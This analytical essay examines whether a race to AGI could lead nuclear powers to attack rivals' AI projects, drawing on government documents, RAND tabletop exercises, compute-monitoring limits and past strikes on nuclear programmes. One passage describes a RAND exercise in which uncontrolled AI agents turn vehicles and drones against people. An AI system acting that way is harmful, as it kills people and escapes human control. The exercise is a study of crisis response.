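B could fear an attack even if it doubted that the attack would succeed completely. It might think that A's leaders believed it would, or that they would accept losing a few cities to avoid losing many. Fearon thinks a planned attack is unlikely and worries more about a crisis in which each side fears that the other is about to strike. A can't easily reassure B, because to prove that it hasn't found B's submarines, it would have to reveal what its sensors can do, and B might assume that A was hiding its best sensors.

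The precautions can also be dangerous. Pimpale expects worried governments to rely more on launching as soon as their sensors report an attack, which leaves little time to notice a false alarm. Winter-Levy says governments might also let lower-ranking officers decide to launch, in case a cyberattack cuts off the leadership.

Suppose during a confrontation over Taiwan, Chinese commanders suspect that an American AI has located their missile trucks. They order the trucks out of their garrisons, which makes China's deterrent safer. American commanders see the trucks leaving in satellite images and have to decide whether China is protecting its missiles or preparing to fire them. If they believe their AI could destroy the missiles now but not after the trucks have scattered, they also have a reason to decide quickly.

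## Do national security establishments believe AGI would be decisive?

Even if Fearon is right that AGI is unlikely to defeat a nuclear deterrent, a government that believed otherwise might still attack. Much therefore depends on what the people who run armies, intelligence agencies and defence ministries believe. Reports of their views often run together three propositions:

- AI matters for military power.
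- AGI is near.
- The first state to build AGI would gain a decisive and lasting advantage.

State B has a strong motive for a preventive attack only if it thinks that AGI is near and would be decisive. Believing that AI matters is not enough, since defence ministries believe the same about satellites and hypersonic missiles. An official might also hold the first belief without the second, expecting AGI next year but thinking that every serious rival will have it six months later.

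RAND (2026) makes a similar distinction. It compares national competition over AI to a pentathlon in which developing AGI is one event and turning AI into military power is another.

### What counts as evidence

Budgets and orders are the best guide to what a government believes, because it loses money or time if the belief is wrong. Military doctrine is the next best because it shapes what officers train for, although the committees that write it tend to include every promising technology. Exercises show how officials reason when told that AGI is arriving, but the organisers choose that premise. Interviews can be franker than official documents, but people free to talk have often left office. Speeches are the weakest evidence, since a leader may only want to please an industry or worry a rival.

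Budgets change slowly, which is a serious drawback. They mostly reflect what officials thought some years ago, and part of the spending is secret. If a president became convinced last week that AGI would be decisive, it would show up in speeches and private conversations first.

A government that firmly believed AGI was near and decisive might take over its leading laboratories or put them under military guard. It would probably look for ways to hold back rival projects, and it would hesitate to spend decades building weapons that a rival's AGI could make useless. Each of these could have another explanation, but general enthusiasm for AI would not easily explain all of them together.

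### American plans and orders

The official American text closest to all three propositions is a recommendation in the 2024 report of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a bipartisan panel that advises Congress. The commission called for a Manhattan Project-like programme "dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI, as quoted by Rendall and colleagues. It also wanted multiyear contracts for AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the Pentagon's highest priority rating for the supplies they would need. Such a crash programme makes little sense unless AGI is within reach and being first is worth a great deal. But the commission has no power to start one, so its recommendation is evidence only of what its members thought.

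In November 2025, Trump launched the Genesis Mission and compared it to the Manhattan Project. Under the mission, the Department of Energy is to use AI, supercomputers and the national laboratories' data to speed up scientific research. This depends on AI being useful to science, which someone could believe without expecting AGI.

Trump's orders to the armed forces and intelligence agencies are mostly about using AI faster. According to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026), Trump signed a memorandum in June directing them to speed up adoption, adapt the best commercial and open-source technology, and ensure that the systems they use are steerable and controllable. Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026) adds that agencies must guard frontier models, and the data centres that run them, against foreign adversaries. Guarding models looks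 more like the behaviour of a government that expects AGI to be decisive, but governments also protect technology they don't consider decisive, such as jet engine designs and drug formulas. The White House's executive order on AI from the same month, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, refers to protecting American ingenuity and intellectual property from theft, and its first instructions concern the cyber defence of government networks.

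The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 is more aggressive about speed. Pete Hegseth, the department's head, wanted the military to have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release, and judged that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment. This shows a very firm belief that AI matters, but under the strategy the United States has to renew its military advantage with every release, which is almost the opposite of gaining a lasting advantage from one breakthrough. The National Security Strategy of late 2025 likewise lists AI alongside biotechnology and quantum computing as fields in which American technology and standards should lead.

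The defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2026 requires the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, which must consider AGI, study what adversaries are doing about it, and report to Congress. Congress therefore doesn't regard AGI as a fantasy, but it would probably have asked for more than a committee if it were sure that AGI would be decisive.

In January 2026, Representatives Bill Foster and Ted Lieu joined experts from RAND, the Carnegie Endowment and elsewhere at a meeting on the global risks of AGI. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports that participants regarded the idea of AGI as contested but broadly agreed that more capable and autonomous AI could threaten national security and global stability. They expected the risks to emerge as AI systems improved, rather than to depend on a single milestone. Without a clear milestone, it is harder to believe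 that reaching AGI first would be decisive.

The US Navy's Columbia-class submarine programme will cost well over $100 billion. The Navy would be unlikely to spend this much on boats meant to last for decades if it expected a Chinese AGI to make submarines easy to find by 2035. The spending is weaker evidence than its size suggests, because the Navy committed to the programme before most officials had heard of AGI, and the old submarines are wearing out. It also isn't evidence about whether the Navy thinks an American AGI could find Chinese submarines.

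### Trump's statements and the Super Intelligence Force

Trump sounds much more certain than these documents. Rendall and colleagues quote him as proclaiming "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there. Read literally, the slogan means that AI is decisive, but it doesn't mention AGI or explain what winning would consist of. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a more ordinary kind of winning, in which the country with the largest AI ecosystem sets global standards and enjoys broad economic and military benefits. This would be like dominating the market for aircraft or software, which China would dislike but which wouldn't leave it defenceless.

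On 4 October 2026, Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force". The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) describes it as a task force that will coordinate the federal government's work on AI, although the name suggests a military unit or a crash programme to build superintelligence. Trump did not say what powers it would have. His stated aim is to "ensure that America continues to lead the World" in AI (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026), and he called the technology bigger than the Industrial Revolution and the internet.

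Its leaders are the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton; the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which handles consumer protection and competition; the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and the director of the office that manages the civil service. Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead new 'Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that they will consult consumers, religious organisations and infrastructure providers as well as AI companies. DiMolfetta's *US spy chief tapped as White House AI czar* (2026) reports that Clayton's wider AI role covers domestic technology and economic policy. This looks like a body for settling disputes about AI policy, but two of its four leaders work in national security, so its role could change.

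Clayton came closer than Trump to stating a belief in first-mover advantage. "The risk of not being first is high," Clayton told the *Wall Street Journal*, adding that falling behind would increase the danger from known and unknown adversaries. But The News International reports that in the same interview Clayton, a former chair of the Securities and Exchange Commission, compared the future oversight of AI to the risk models that financial firms developed with their regulators. Someone who expected AGI to disarm China would be unlikely to make that comparison.

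Chinese analysts have to interpret all this from outside. They see a president who says the winner of AI wins everything, and a Super Intelligence Force whose leaders include the top US intelligence official. They may give less weight to the FTC chairman and the religious groups, which is the same kind of mistake American commentators make about China.

Hedged statements also become stronger as people repeat them. In March 2025, Jim Mitre of RAND told the Senate Armed Services Committee that AGI "might enable a significant first-mover advantage" if a decisive "wonder weapon" suddenly emerged. The Washington Times (2025) quotes his example, an AI so good at finding weaknesses in cyber defences that it could carry out a "splendid first cyber strike". Such a strike would prevent the victim from retaliating with a cyberattack, but the attacker would still have to deal with the victim's nuclear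 weapons. Someone who remembered only the phrase "decisive wonder weapon" could easily conclude that RAND had told the Senate that AGI would be decisive.

### RAND's exercises

RAND has been simulating AGI crises. Girven, who works on the project, describes 52 runs of nine scenarios over about a year, in which the players included policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders. In each two-hour exercise, a group advises the US president, usually playing the officials who would do so in a real crisis.

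The "Two Moonshots" scenario is the most relevant to preventive attack. *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) summarises six runs of it. The players first receive intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion on reaching AGI within 12 months. They then learn that a leading American company says it has already reached AGI and wants direct government support.

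The players disagreed about whether AGI would bring a lasting advantage. They debated how exactly the United States would be worse off if China developed AGI first, and they wanted the government to be able to find out quickly whether the advantage would last. They also had to judge whether the technical claims were true, since both the Chinese timetable and the company's announcement might have been wishful thinking.

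Players' beliefs about first-mover advantage strongly affected their recommendations. Those who thought AGI would give such an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, fast enough that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. These beliefs also affected how seriously players considered measures that would help American AI but might undermine stability with China in a crisis. Players who worried more about falling behind than about threats to humanity favoured countering China's progress or speeding up America's. Those who worried more about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead in return for an understanding with Beijing.

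This is good evidence that the belief would matter if officials held it, but weaker evidence that they do hold it, because participants were told as part of the scenario that AGI was imminent and that China was racing for it. Even with those premises and several rounds of expert briefing and argument, they did not agree that being first would be decisive. The exercises also support treating the three propositions separately, because nearly all the participants could agree that AI mattered and still disagree about whether to risk a confrontation over it.

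A second scenario, "Robot Insurgency", shows that much also depends on whom the players blame. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes runs in which a cyberattack turns vehicles, drones and infrastructure against their users and kills 26 people in Los Angeles, while similar attacks are under way around the world. A week later, in the second half of the exercise, the players learn that uncontrolled AI agents are responsible.

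Before they knew this, the players considered very different responses. If China was behind the attack, they considered it an act of war and thought the United States should move to preempt Chinese action in places such as the Taiwan Strait. If terrorists had done it, they wanted an international coalition that included China. If a rogue AI had done it, they wanted to work with China immediately to lock down networks. They recognised that the United States could not mobilise against China near Taiwan and seek its close cooperation at the same time.

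Smith and colleagues list who took part in the four runs, which began in spring 2025:

| Run | Current or former US officials | Analysts from RAND and elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 12 |
| 2 | 3 | 10 |
| 3 | 1 | 11 |
| 4 | 11 | 0 |

Analysts therefore outnumbered officials by about two to one overall, and only the last run resembled a real government meeting. The officials included political appointees, civil servants and military officers from the Pentagon, the State Department, the Treasury, the Commerce Department and the intelligence agencies. RAND chose many of them because their offices dealt with AI or they had shown an interest in it, so they were probably more willing than their colleagues to take AGI seriously.

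Later exercises have been larger but less relevant to this question. *Infinite Potential* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs, with 119 participants in total, of a scenario in which the accidental release of an AI-designed virus causes a pandemic. People who play it learn to worry about who else can misuse AI, which has little to do with who builds AGI first.

### What senior figures told OpenAI

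For *AI and International Security*, Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior people in national security and a few experts on economics and technology. The 18 they thank by name include H. R. McMaster, national security adviser in Trump's first term; Jon Finer and Anne Neuberger, deputy national security advisers under President Biden; Colin Kahl, a former head of policy at the Pentagon; and the director of the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory. Few of the 18 held government posts at the time, and one was OpenAI's chief economist. The interviews therefore show what experienced insiders thought in early 2026, but not what the people making Trump's decisions thought.

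None of the interviewees were confident that they could predict how AI would affect international security, and none thought anyone knew the best course of action. Jack Shanahan, a retired general who ran the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, described decision-makers as torn between claims that AI will end the human race and claims that it can't add four-digit numbers. Despite his uncertainty, Shanahan took AI seriously and thought it could become a central driver of strategic stability by itself.

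Many of the interviewees thought the ability of armed forces to absorb the technology mattered most. Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, compared an army that can't use AI to somebody sitting before a feast with their jaw wired shut. ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber* adds that he considers it a strategic error to count on a future "messianic" AGI instead of using today's "spiky" AI, which is brilliant at some tasks and poor at others. Danzig is alarmed about AI, and has written about the "fierce urgency" of preparing for it in cybersecurity, but he doesn't organise his thinking around AGI.

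Pat Fitch, a deputy director at Los Alamos, came closest to endorsing a decisive advantage. Fitch thought getting there first mattered most, and imagined a country that quietly used AI to put fusion power on the grid or develop a $500 electric car, and so came to "own the economy of the world". Even this advantage would be economic, depend on turning AI into products, and take years.

One unnamed expert said, "We don't have an information gap, we have a visceral belief gap," meaning that decision-makers have read the briefings but have not taken in what they mean. Pruet and colleagues conclude that officials need to use the technology and experiment with it themselves. In context, the expert was describing how hard it is to get institutions to act on AI at all, including the AI that already exists, and was not claiming that officials secretly know AGI will be decisive and refuse to face it.

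The American establishment seems to believe firmly that AI matters and increasingly to think that AGI might be near. The idea that AGI would give a decisive and lasting advantage has influential supporters, some of them close to power, but it doesn't yet explain much of what the government does. Secret planning for attacks on foreign AI projects would be the main exception, but if it exists, it is very unlikely to appear in public documents.

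### China's plans

The most authoritative Chinese texts are about using AI throughout the economy. The State Council, China's cabinet, called AI a new focus of international competition in its 2017 plan for a new generation of AI, and set the goal of making China the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030. Its "AI Plus" guidelines of August 2025 set targets for AI agents and AI-enabled devices to reach more than 70 per cent of their potential users by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. In its recommendations for the 2026–2030 five-year plan, adopted in October 2025, the Communist Party called for China to seize the commanding heights in the industrial application of AI.

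When the Party uses a phrase such as "seize the commanding heights", the object of the sentence is industrial application, so it means factories, hospitals and local government offices that use AI well. The phrase sounds like a bid for world domination only in translation. Countries can race to adopt AI in this way, but there is no moment at which one of them wins.

China's leadership has also shown some interest in AGI. After a meeting in April 2023, the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, said that China should attach importance to developing AGI and to preventing the risks. At a Politburo study session on AI two years later, Xi Jinping called for self-reliance in chips and software, strongly emphasized applications, and warned of unprecedented risks. This fits the CNAS finding that AGI is moving up Beijing's list of priorities.

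Some Chinese scientists want their government to do more. In March 2023, Zhu Songchun, who runs an AGI research institute in Beijing and belongs to China's top political advisory body, urged the government to treat AGI like "two bombs, one satellite", the crash programme that gave Mao's China nuclear weapons and space rockets. The American commission made a very similar proposal the following year. Zhu also doubts that large language models will lead to AGI, which shows that someone in China can consider AGI supremely important without believing that American companies are about to build it.

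American analysts often infer a great deal from Chinese leaders' speeches. *Red Kraken*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), argues that a speech Xi gave in July 2026 shows he intends to dominate the AI race. Even if that is right, he could want to dominate the industry without believing that whoever builds AGI first can disarm everyone else. He has used similarly ambitious language about other technologies for years.

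The exercise in *Red Kraken* also provides little evidence about Chinese beliefs, because an AI agent played China. The agent attacked the contractors that move American military supplies, and when the American side defended them, it corrupted the data and software that the military used to plan deliveries. AI could plausibly matter in this way in a war over Taiwan without being AGI.

All the Chinese evidence could be misleading, because the Party can keep a large project secret and may have reasons to play AGI down in public. A country with fewer advanced chips would not want to tell the world that everything depends on them, and it would benefit if the Americans relaxed. But the State Council's targets are instructions to thousands of Chinese officials, whose careers may depend on meeting them, so targets set to mislead foreigners would misdirect those officials too.

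### Chinese military thinking

For years, the People's Liberation Army (PLA) has expected AI to change warfare. China's 2019 defence white paper said that war was evolving towards "informationised" warfare, which relies on networks and data, and that "intelligent" warfare was on the horizon. At the 2022 Party congress, Xi called for faster development of unmanned and intelligent combat forces. This doctrine firmly commits the PLA to the view that AI matters, but it describes a gradual change in how armies fight, like the arrival of computers.

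Purchases are more concrete evidence, although the best published count is now old. In *Harnessed Lightning* (2021), Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy examined 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 Chinese military procurement records from 2020. They estimated that the PLA was spending at least $1.6 billion a year on AI, about as much as the US military. Much of the equipment was for autonomous vehicles, intelligence analysis, and predicting when machines would need repair, all sensible purchases for an army that wanted better drones and fewer breakdowns.

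Chinese defence experts also have doubts that rarely appear in speeches. In *China's Military AI Roadblocks* (2024), Sam Bresnick studied 59 of their journal articles. The writers worried that the PLA had too little good military data, that its networks and sensors were inadequate, and that commanders could not trust AI systems untested in battle. Many also thought the United States was ahead. Officers with these concerns would probably expect even a brilliant AGI to face the same obstacles for some time.

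Chinese military researchers tend to treat Western laboratories as an extension of American state power. This is concerning because if a company announced AGI, some of them might assume that the American armed forces already had it. In "Two Moonshots", by contrast, the American players weren't sure they could believe their own company.

China's nuclear build-up indicates that its leaders already worry that technology could weaken their deterrent, and that they have so far responded by building more missiles. The Pentagon estimated that China had a little over 200 warheads in 2020 and more than 600 by 2024, and China has built hundreds of new missile silos. Many Western specialists think the build-up is partly a response to American missile defences and precision weapons. It began before the current excitement about AGI, so it can't be a reaction to that.

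The public evidence supports Mazarr and Delaney's account of the Chinese debate. China's establishment firmly believes that AI matters but is divided about whether AGI is near. There is little sign that it thinks an American AGI would be decisive, though this conclusion is less certain than the one about the United States because China's government is secretive.

### Russia, Britain and other nuclear states

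In a talk to Russian schoolchildren at the start of the school year in September 2017, Vladimir Putin said that whoever became the leader in artificial intelligence would become the ruler of the world. He went on to say that a monopoly would be undesirable and that Russia would share its knowledge if it took the lead. His first remark is the most quoted sentence on the subject, and people have cited it ever since as proof that great powers think AI is decisive, despite its audience and what he said next.

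Russia's weapons programmes are better evidence. When Putin presented the Poseidon torpedo and other new nuclear weapons in 2018, he said they were a response to American missile defence. Since the invasion of Ukraine, Russia has invested heavily in drones and set up a separate branch of its armed forces for them. Its leaders clearly fear losing their deterrent to superior technology, perhaps more than any other government does, but the technology they have focused on is interceptors, not AGI. If they came to think that AGI could produce much better interceptors, they could easily come to fear AGI too.

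The British government takes advanced AI seriously, and its well-regarded AI Security Institute tests the leading models. In its 2025 Strategic Defence Review, the government promised £1 billion for a "digital targeting web" to connect sensors and weapons, and £15 billion for nuclear warheads. Britain relies entirely on submarines for its nuclear deterrent, so it has more reason than most countries to worry about AI that could find them, but it is still building four new missile submarines.

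The British institute also worked with RAND Europe and Mila, a Canadian AI institute, on exercises for senior officials. In RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse*, groups of 15 to 20 officials play cabinet ministers while criminals use a government-backed model for cyberattacks. Then a rival model with the same abilities and few safeguards becomes available for anyone to download. European officials are preparing for powerful AI to spread quickly, which would prevent anyone from keeping a decisive lead for long.

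The remaining nuclear states have said much less about AGI. France created an agency for military AI in 2024, and North Korea's Kim Jong Un has promoted AI for attack drones. Both governments treat AI as a useful military tool. None of the remaining nuclear states could easily attack an American or Chinese AI project without risking its own destruction, so their beliefs about AGI matter less here. Those beliefs would matter more if these states reacted to an AI breakthrough by changing how they operate their nuclear weapons.

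### How quickly beliefs could change

Stalin's reaction to the atomic bomb is a good example of a visceral belief gap. Soviet spies had been sending detailed reports on the Manhattan Project for years, and the Soviet Union had a small project of its own, but it took the demonstration at Hiroshima to convince Stalin to give that project top priority.

An AI system could also demonstrate its power, perhaps by locating every submarine in a naval exercise or shutting down a country's air defences in an actual war. A visible run of automated AI research might convince some officials, especially if it produced new weapons. The timing would matter a great deal. An early demonstration might alarm B's complacent leaders within a few weeks, but by the time of a late one, state A might already be too strong to attack.

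An attack also requires two beliefs, and their probabilities multiply. Suppose Chinese leaders see a 40 per cent chance that the United States will soon have AGI, and a 25 per cent chance that it would be decisive if so. They then see a 10 per cent chance of the outcome they fear. That is below both thresholds in the earlier example based on Fearon's condition, where B attacked when the chance rose above one in six if its losses from war would equal a tenth of the stake, or above about 44 per cent if they would equal three-tenths.

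If rapid American progress convinces them that AGI is 90 per cent likely to arrive soon, but they remain as doubtful as before that it would be decisive, the combined chance rises to about 22 per cent. That is enough for an attack if they expect the war to do them little damage, but not if they expect it to do them great damage. To reach 44 per cent, they would also have to think AGI had a roughly even chance of being decisive. News about AI progress alone is therefore unlikely to persuade a government to risk a very destructive war. The government would also need a reason to think that its nuclear weapons might stop protecting it.

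Better evidence could also make governments less worried. If AGI arrived and armies took years to make use of it, or if rivals caught up within months, the idea of a decisive advantage would be much less convincing. Pruet and colleagues suspect that the present uncertainty has created "false stability", in which governments don't act because they can't tell whether they need to. On that view, the stability could end as soon as experts agreed that AGI would be decisive.

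Governments also learn from each other's behaviour. An American official who wants more money for AI has a strong incentive to describe it as decisive, and loses nothing by exaggerating. Chinese officials who hear this often enough may conclude that the Americans know something they don't.

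## Would an attack on an AI project work, and would it stay limited?

Even a government convinced that a rival's AGI would be decisive would have to know when to attack, set the project back far enough to matter, and keep the fighting from growing into a war between great powers.

### Knowing when to act

State B can easily find state A's largest data centres. The biggest draw as much electricity as a city, satellites can photograph their cooling equipment, and American companies describe them to investors. But B can't see what the chips inside are doing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give the example of a company that spends 66 per cent of its computing power on making its models more capable. If it agreed to slow down, that share might fall to 20 per cent, with 51 per cent going to customers, but the buildings would look the same from orbit. Dean and Larsen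 would check such a promise with logs of every job the chips run and audits inside the company, which a hostile intelligence service can't carry out.

Analysts have often judged how capable models are by the size of their training runs, assuming that the most capable models need the most computing power. In 2023 the Biden administration told companies to report any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no known model had then crossed. But on 4 December 2026 Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, had stayed under that threshold. He attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to better algorithms.

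Rough arithmetic shows how little 10^26 operations now require. An Nvidia H100, released in 2022, can do about 10^15 operations a second, and developers might get 40 per cent of that in training. At that rate, 30,000 H100s would need about three months. xAI's Colossus 1, which opened in 2024 with about 100,000, would need one month. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* reports that the record for computing capacity at a single site has doubled every seven months since then. If that has continued, the largest site today has 16 times the capacity of Colossus 1 and could in principle finish the run in two days.

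A very large data centre is good evidence that a country is in the race, but poor evidence of how close it is to winning. B could watch A's biggest site for a year while the important training run took place at an older one. A red line based on computing power would be either so low that it covered many ordinary data centres or so high that A could overtake B without crossing it.

backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, calls the figure bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring computing power, and one reply adds that it makes covert projects easier. Another reply points out that Kaplan's figure covers most of the year's Claude models, not all, so the strongest may have used more. Research also takes far more computing power than the final training run, because developers have to try many ideas that fail. Kaplan still considers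 computing power perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

Even people inside the laboratories find progress hard to measure. The usual measure is pretraining loss, which shows how badly a model predicts text before developers train it to do tasks. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* gives figures from Kaplan's essay for three successive Claude models. Their losses were almost identical, but they scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's own index of abilities because the training after pretraining had improved. OpenAI's losses have fallen four to ten times as fast since the start of 2026 as they did from 2022 to 2025, but its models' abilities have not improved at a correspondingly faster rate, and researchers don't agree on why.

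In October 2026, Anthropic gave METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, unusual access so it could judge how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that much of the confidential evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very uncertain how to combine it. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added that the abilities most relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. If evaluators with inside access are this uncertain about how fast a laboratory is moving, B's analysts will struggle to establish that A is three months from success.

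For now, B can learn a good deal from what the companies publish. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published loss curves that include unreleased models, to help the industry agree on a safe pace. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledging that this gives competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. Within hours of Kaplan's essay, the Chinese technology publication 机器之心 reported on three unreleased Anthropic models. Its article, *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), says the newest, from November, scored well above the company's best public model.

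But a government that thought its companies were close to a decisive system would probably stop them from publishing, and rivals might take the silence as a warning. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American and British scientists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, concluded that they were working on a bomb, and wrote to Stalin. He was right that the Americans had a project, but he couldn't tell from the missing papers that they were three years from finishing.

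Spies inside the laboratory would be B's best source of information. If they could copy the model, B could test it directly instead of guessing. B would be most tempted to attack if its spies could report a breakthrough but could not copy the model.

### Setting the project back

A nuclear weapons programme depends on a few kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium. Producing enough for the first bomb usually takes years in one or two expensive plants. If an attacker destroys those plants before they have produced enough, the programme cannot build a bomb, however good its scientists are.

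An AI project has nothing quite like this material. A trained model with two trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up four terabytes, which fits on a portable drive, and A can keep copies wherever it likes. An attack would destroy some of the chips A needs to run the model and train the next one. That would be a serious loss, but other chips can do the same work.

The researchers and their knowledge would also survive most attacks. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, examined 36 improvements in training methods that went into two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. The inventors could have developed about half of these improvements with only eight H100 chips. After an attack, A's researchers could therefore continue much of their work on whatever chips were left.

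An attack may do more damage now than it would have a few years ago, because AI systems do a growing share of AI research and run on the same chips that human researchers use. Destroying a data centre would deprive those researchers of equipment, as it would have before, but it would also halt some of the research that AI systems do.

Suppose research proceeds in proportion to the computing power available for it, and A needs a year to replace what it loses. If B destroys half of A's chips, research runs at half speed for a year and the project falls six months behind. But if A had been using half of its chips to serve customers, it could use all its surviving chips for research and lose no time, though it would lose a lot of revenue. B would then have to destroy four-fifths of A's chips to delay the project by about seven months. A's government could also requisition chips from other companies.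 Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used only 20 to 30 per cent of the world's AI computing power in 2025.

By recent estimates, China is four to nine months behind the United States. A seven-month delay might therefore let it catch up but not keep pace afterwards, and it would then face an enemy that had dispersed its data centres and expected another attack. During an intelligence explosion, even a short delay could help B much more, but it would also harm A the most then and give A the strongest reason to retaliate.

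### The record of preventive strikes

States have attacked nuclear programmes often enough for their experience to be useful, though the estimates of delay are rough and sometimes political.

| Attack | Target | Estimated delay | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 7 June 1981 | Osirak reactor, Iraq | From several years to none | Iraq did not retaliate, but began a larger, secret programme |
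| Israel, 6 September 2007 | Al-Kibar reactor, Syria | Apparently permanent | Syria denied having a reactor and did not retaliate |
| Stuxnet, about 2009–2010 (widely attributed to the United States and Israel) | Centrifuges at Natanz, Iran | From almost nothing to two years | Iran replaced the machines and improved its own cyber forces |
| Israel and the United States, June 2025 | Natanz, Fordow and Isfahan, Iran | From a few months to two years | Iran fired missiles at Israel and at an American base in Qatar; a ceasefire came after 12 days |
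| United States and Israel, from 28 February 2026 | Iran's leaders, armed forces and nuclear sites | No agreed figure | A regional war |

Osirak is the most famous of these attacks and the most disputed. The reactor never operated, and Israeli leaders credited the raid with keeping the bomb from Saddam Hussein. But the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer used Iraqi sources in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011) to argue that the reactor was poorly suited to making weapons and that Iraq had not yet firmly committed to building them. After the raid, Saddam started a secret programme to enrich uranium, which made considerable progress before the 1991 Gulf War and UN inspectors ended it.

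The attack on Syria worked much better. Syria was a poor country with one reactor, which it had built with North Korean help and could not easily replace. Israel did not acknowledge the raid until 2018, so President Assad could play it down and avoid a war he would have lost. A leading AI project is well funded, built domestically and spread over many sites, and its government could hardly play down an air raid.

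The dispute over the 2025 strikes on Iran shows how hard it is to measure success even afterwards. President Trump announced that the strikes had obliterated Iran's main enrichment sites. In an early assessment, the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that they had delayed Iran's nuclear program by a few months, and a Pentagon spokesman later said one to two years. Part of the uncertainty was that inspectors could no longer account for some 400 kilograms of highly enriched uranium. A country that bombed an AI project could likewise never be sure that it had found every copy of the model's weights.

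Iran's experience also suggests that a limited strike may not settle much. The fighting in June 2025 stopped after 12 days, but a far larger war began eight months later. The nuclear programme was only one of the reasons for that war, and the damage the later bombing did to the programme is hard to separate from the earlier damage.

*Targeting Nuclear Programs in War and Peace* (2010), by the political scientists Matthew Fuhrmann and Sarah Kreps, examines the known cases between 1941 and 2000 in which a state attacked a nuclear programme or seriously considered it. A state was more likely to do either when it had previously fought the country building the bomb, when that country was highly autocratic, and when the two had very different foreign policy interests. The odds of success and the danger of retaliation seemed to matter less.

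The United States and China fought each other in Korea and have very different interests, so two of these conditions hold whichever of them is ahead in AI. But the data come mostly from targets that had no nuclear weapons. An attacker did not have to worry much about retaliation from Iraq. Iraq fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear site at Dimona in 1991, when Israel almost certainly had the bomb, but the Gulf War was already under way and the missiles missed.

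### Why nobody bombed China's programme

Two much stronger powers considered attacking China's nuclear programme in the 1960s, and both decided against it. This case is a closer parallel to an attack on an AI project than Osirak is, because China was a huge country that could have fought back.

In July 1963, President Kennedy had his envoy Averell Harriman sound out the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, about acting together to keep China from getting nuclear weapons, but Khrushchev wasn't interested. A State Department study the following spring concluded that a Chinese bomb would change the balance of power too little to justify the risks of an attack. In September 1964, President Johnson's advisers rejected an unprovoked American strike, and China tested its first bomb a month later.

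American analysts had expected that bomb to use plutonium, but when they examined the fallout, they found that China had used enriched uranium, which came from a different plant. Although the United States had excellent aerial and satellite photographs of China's nuclear sites, a strike based on them might have concentrated on the wrong target.

The Soviet Union came closer to attacking in 1969, after Chinese and Soviet troops fought on their border. That August, a Soviet diplomat in Washington asked an American official how the United States would react if the Soviet Union destroyed China's nuclear installations. Chinese leaders took the threat seriously enough to leave Beijing in October and put their forces on alert. By then China had tested a hydrogen bomb, although it had few ways to deliver one, and the Soviets might have faced a long war against an enormous army. The Soviets used the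 threat to get China to negotiate and did not carry it out.

The American decision depended on a judgement about what the bomb would do for China. If the State Department had concluded that the bomb would make China unbeatable, the United States might have decided differently on the same facts. The Soviet decision is more reassuring for AI, since Moscow had strong motives and overwhelming nuclear superiority but still would not attack a state with a small and vulnerable arsenal. If State A were the United States, or even today's China, its arsenal would be much harder to deal with.

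### Keeping the fighting limited

The more B needs to destroy, the less its attack will look limited. In the example above, B had to destroy four-fifths of A's chips to gain seven months. Against the United States or China, this would mean attacking many sites across the country, and Mazarr doubts that either could do this to the other without nuclear weapons. A strike on one or two sites would be easier for A to tolerate, but it would achieve very little. Covert sabotage, the lower part of MAIM's ladder, is safer because it does less damage, but for that reason it also delays A less.

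B's leaders might still take the gamble that Katzke and Futerman describe, hoping that a limited attack would not provoke full retaliation. But even if B aimed its first missiles only at data centres, A's commanders would see missiles heading for their country and have to decide how to respond before they knew the targets. A's government would also have to answer to its citizens, some of whom would have lost relatives. At the same time, the prospect of nuclear war would give both governments a powerful reason to stop. No nuclear power has ever bombed the mainland of another over a technology, so nobody knows whether the two governments would escalate or stop.

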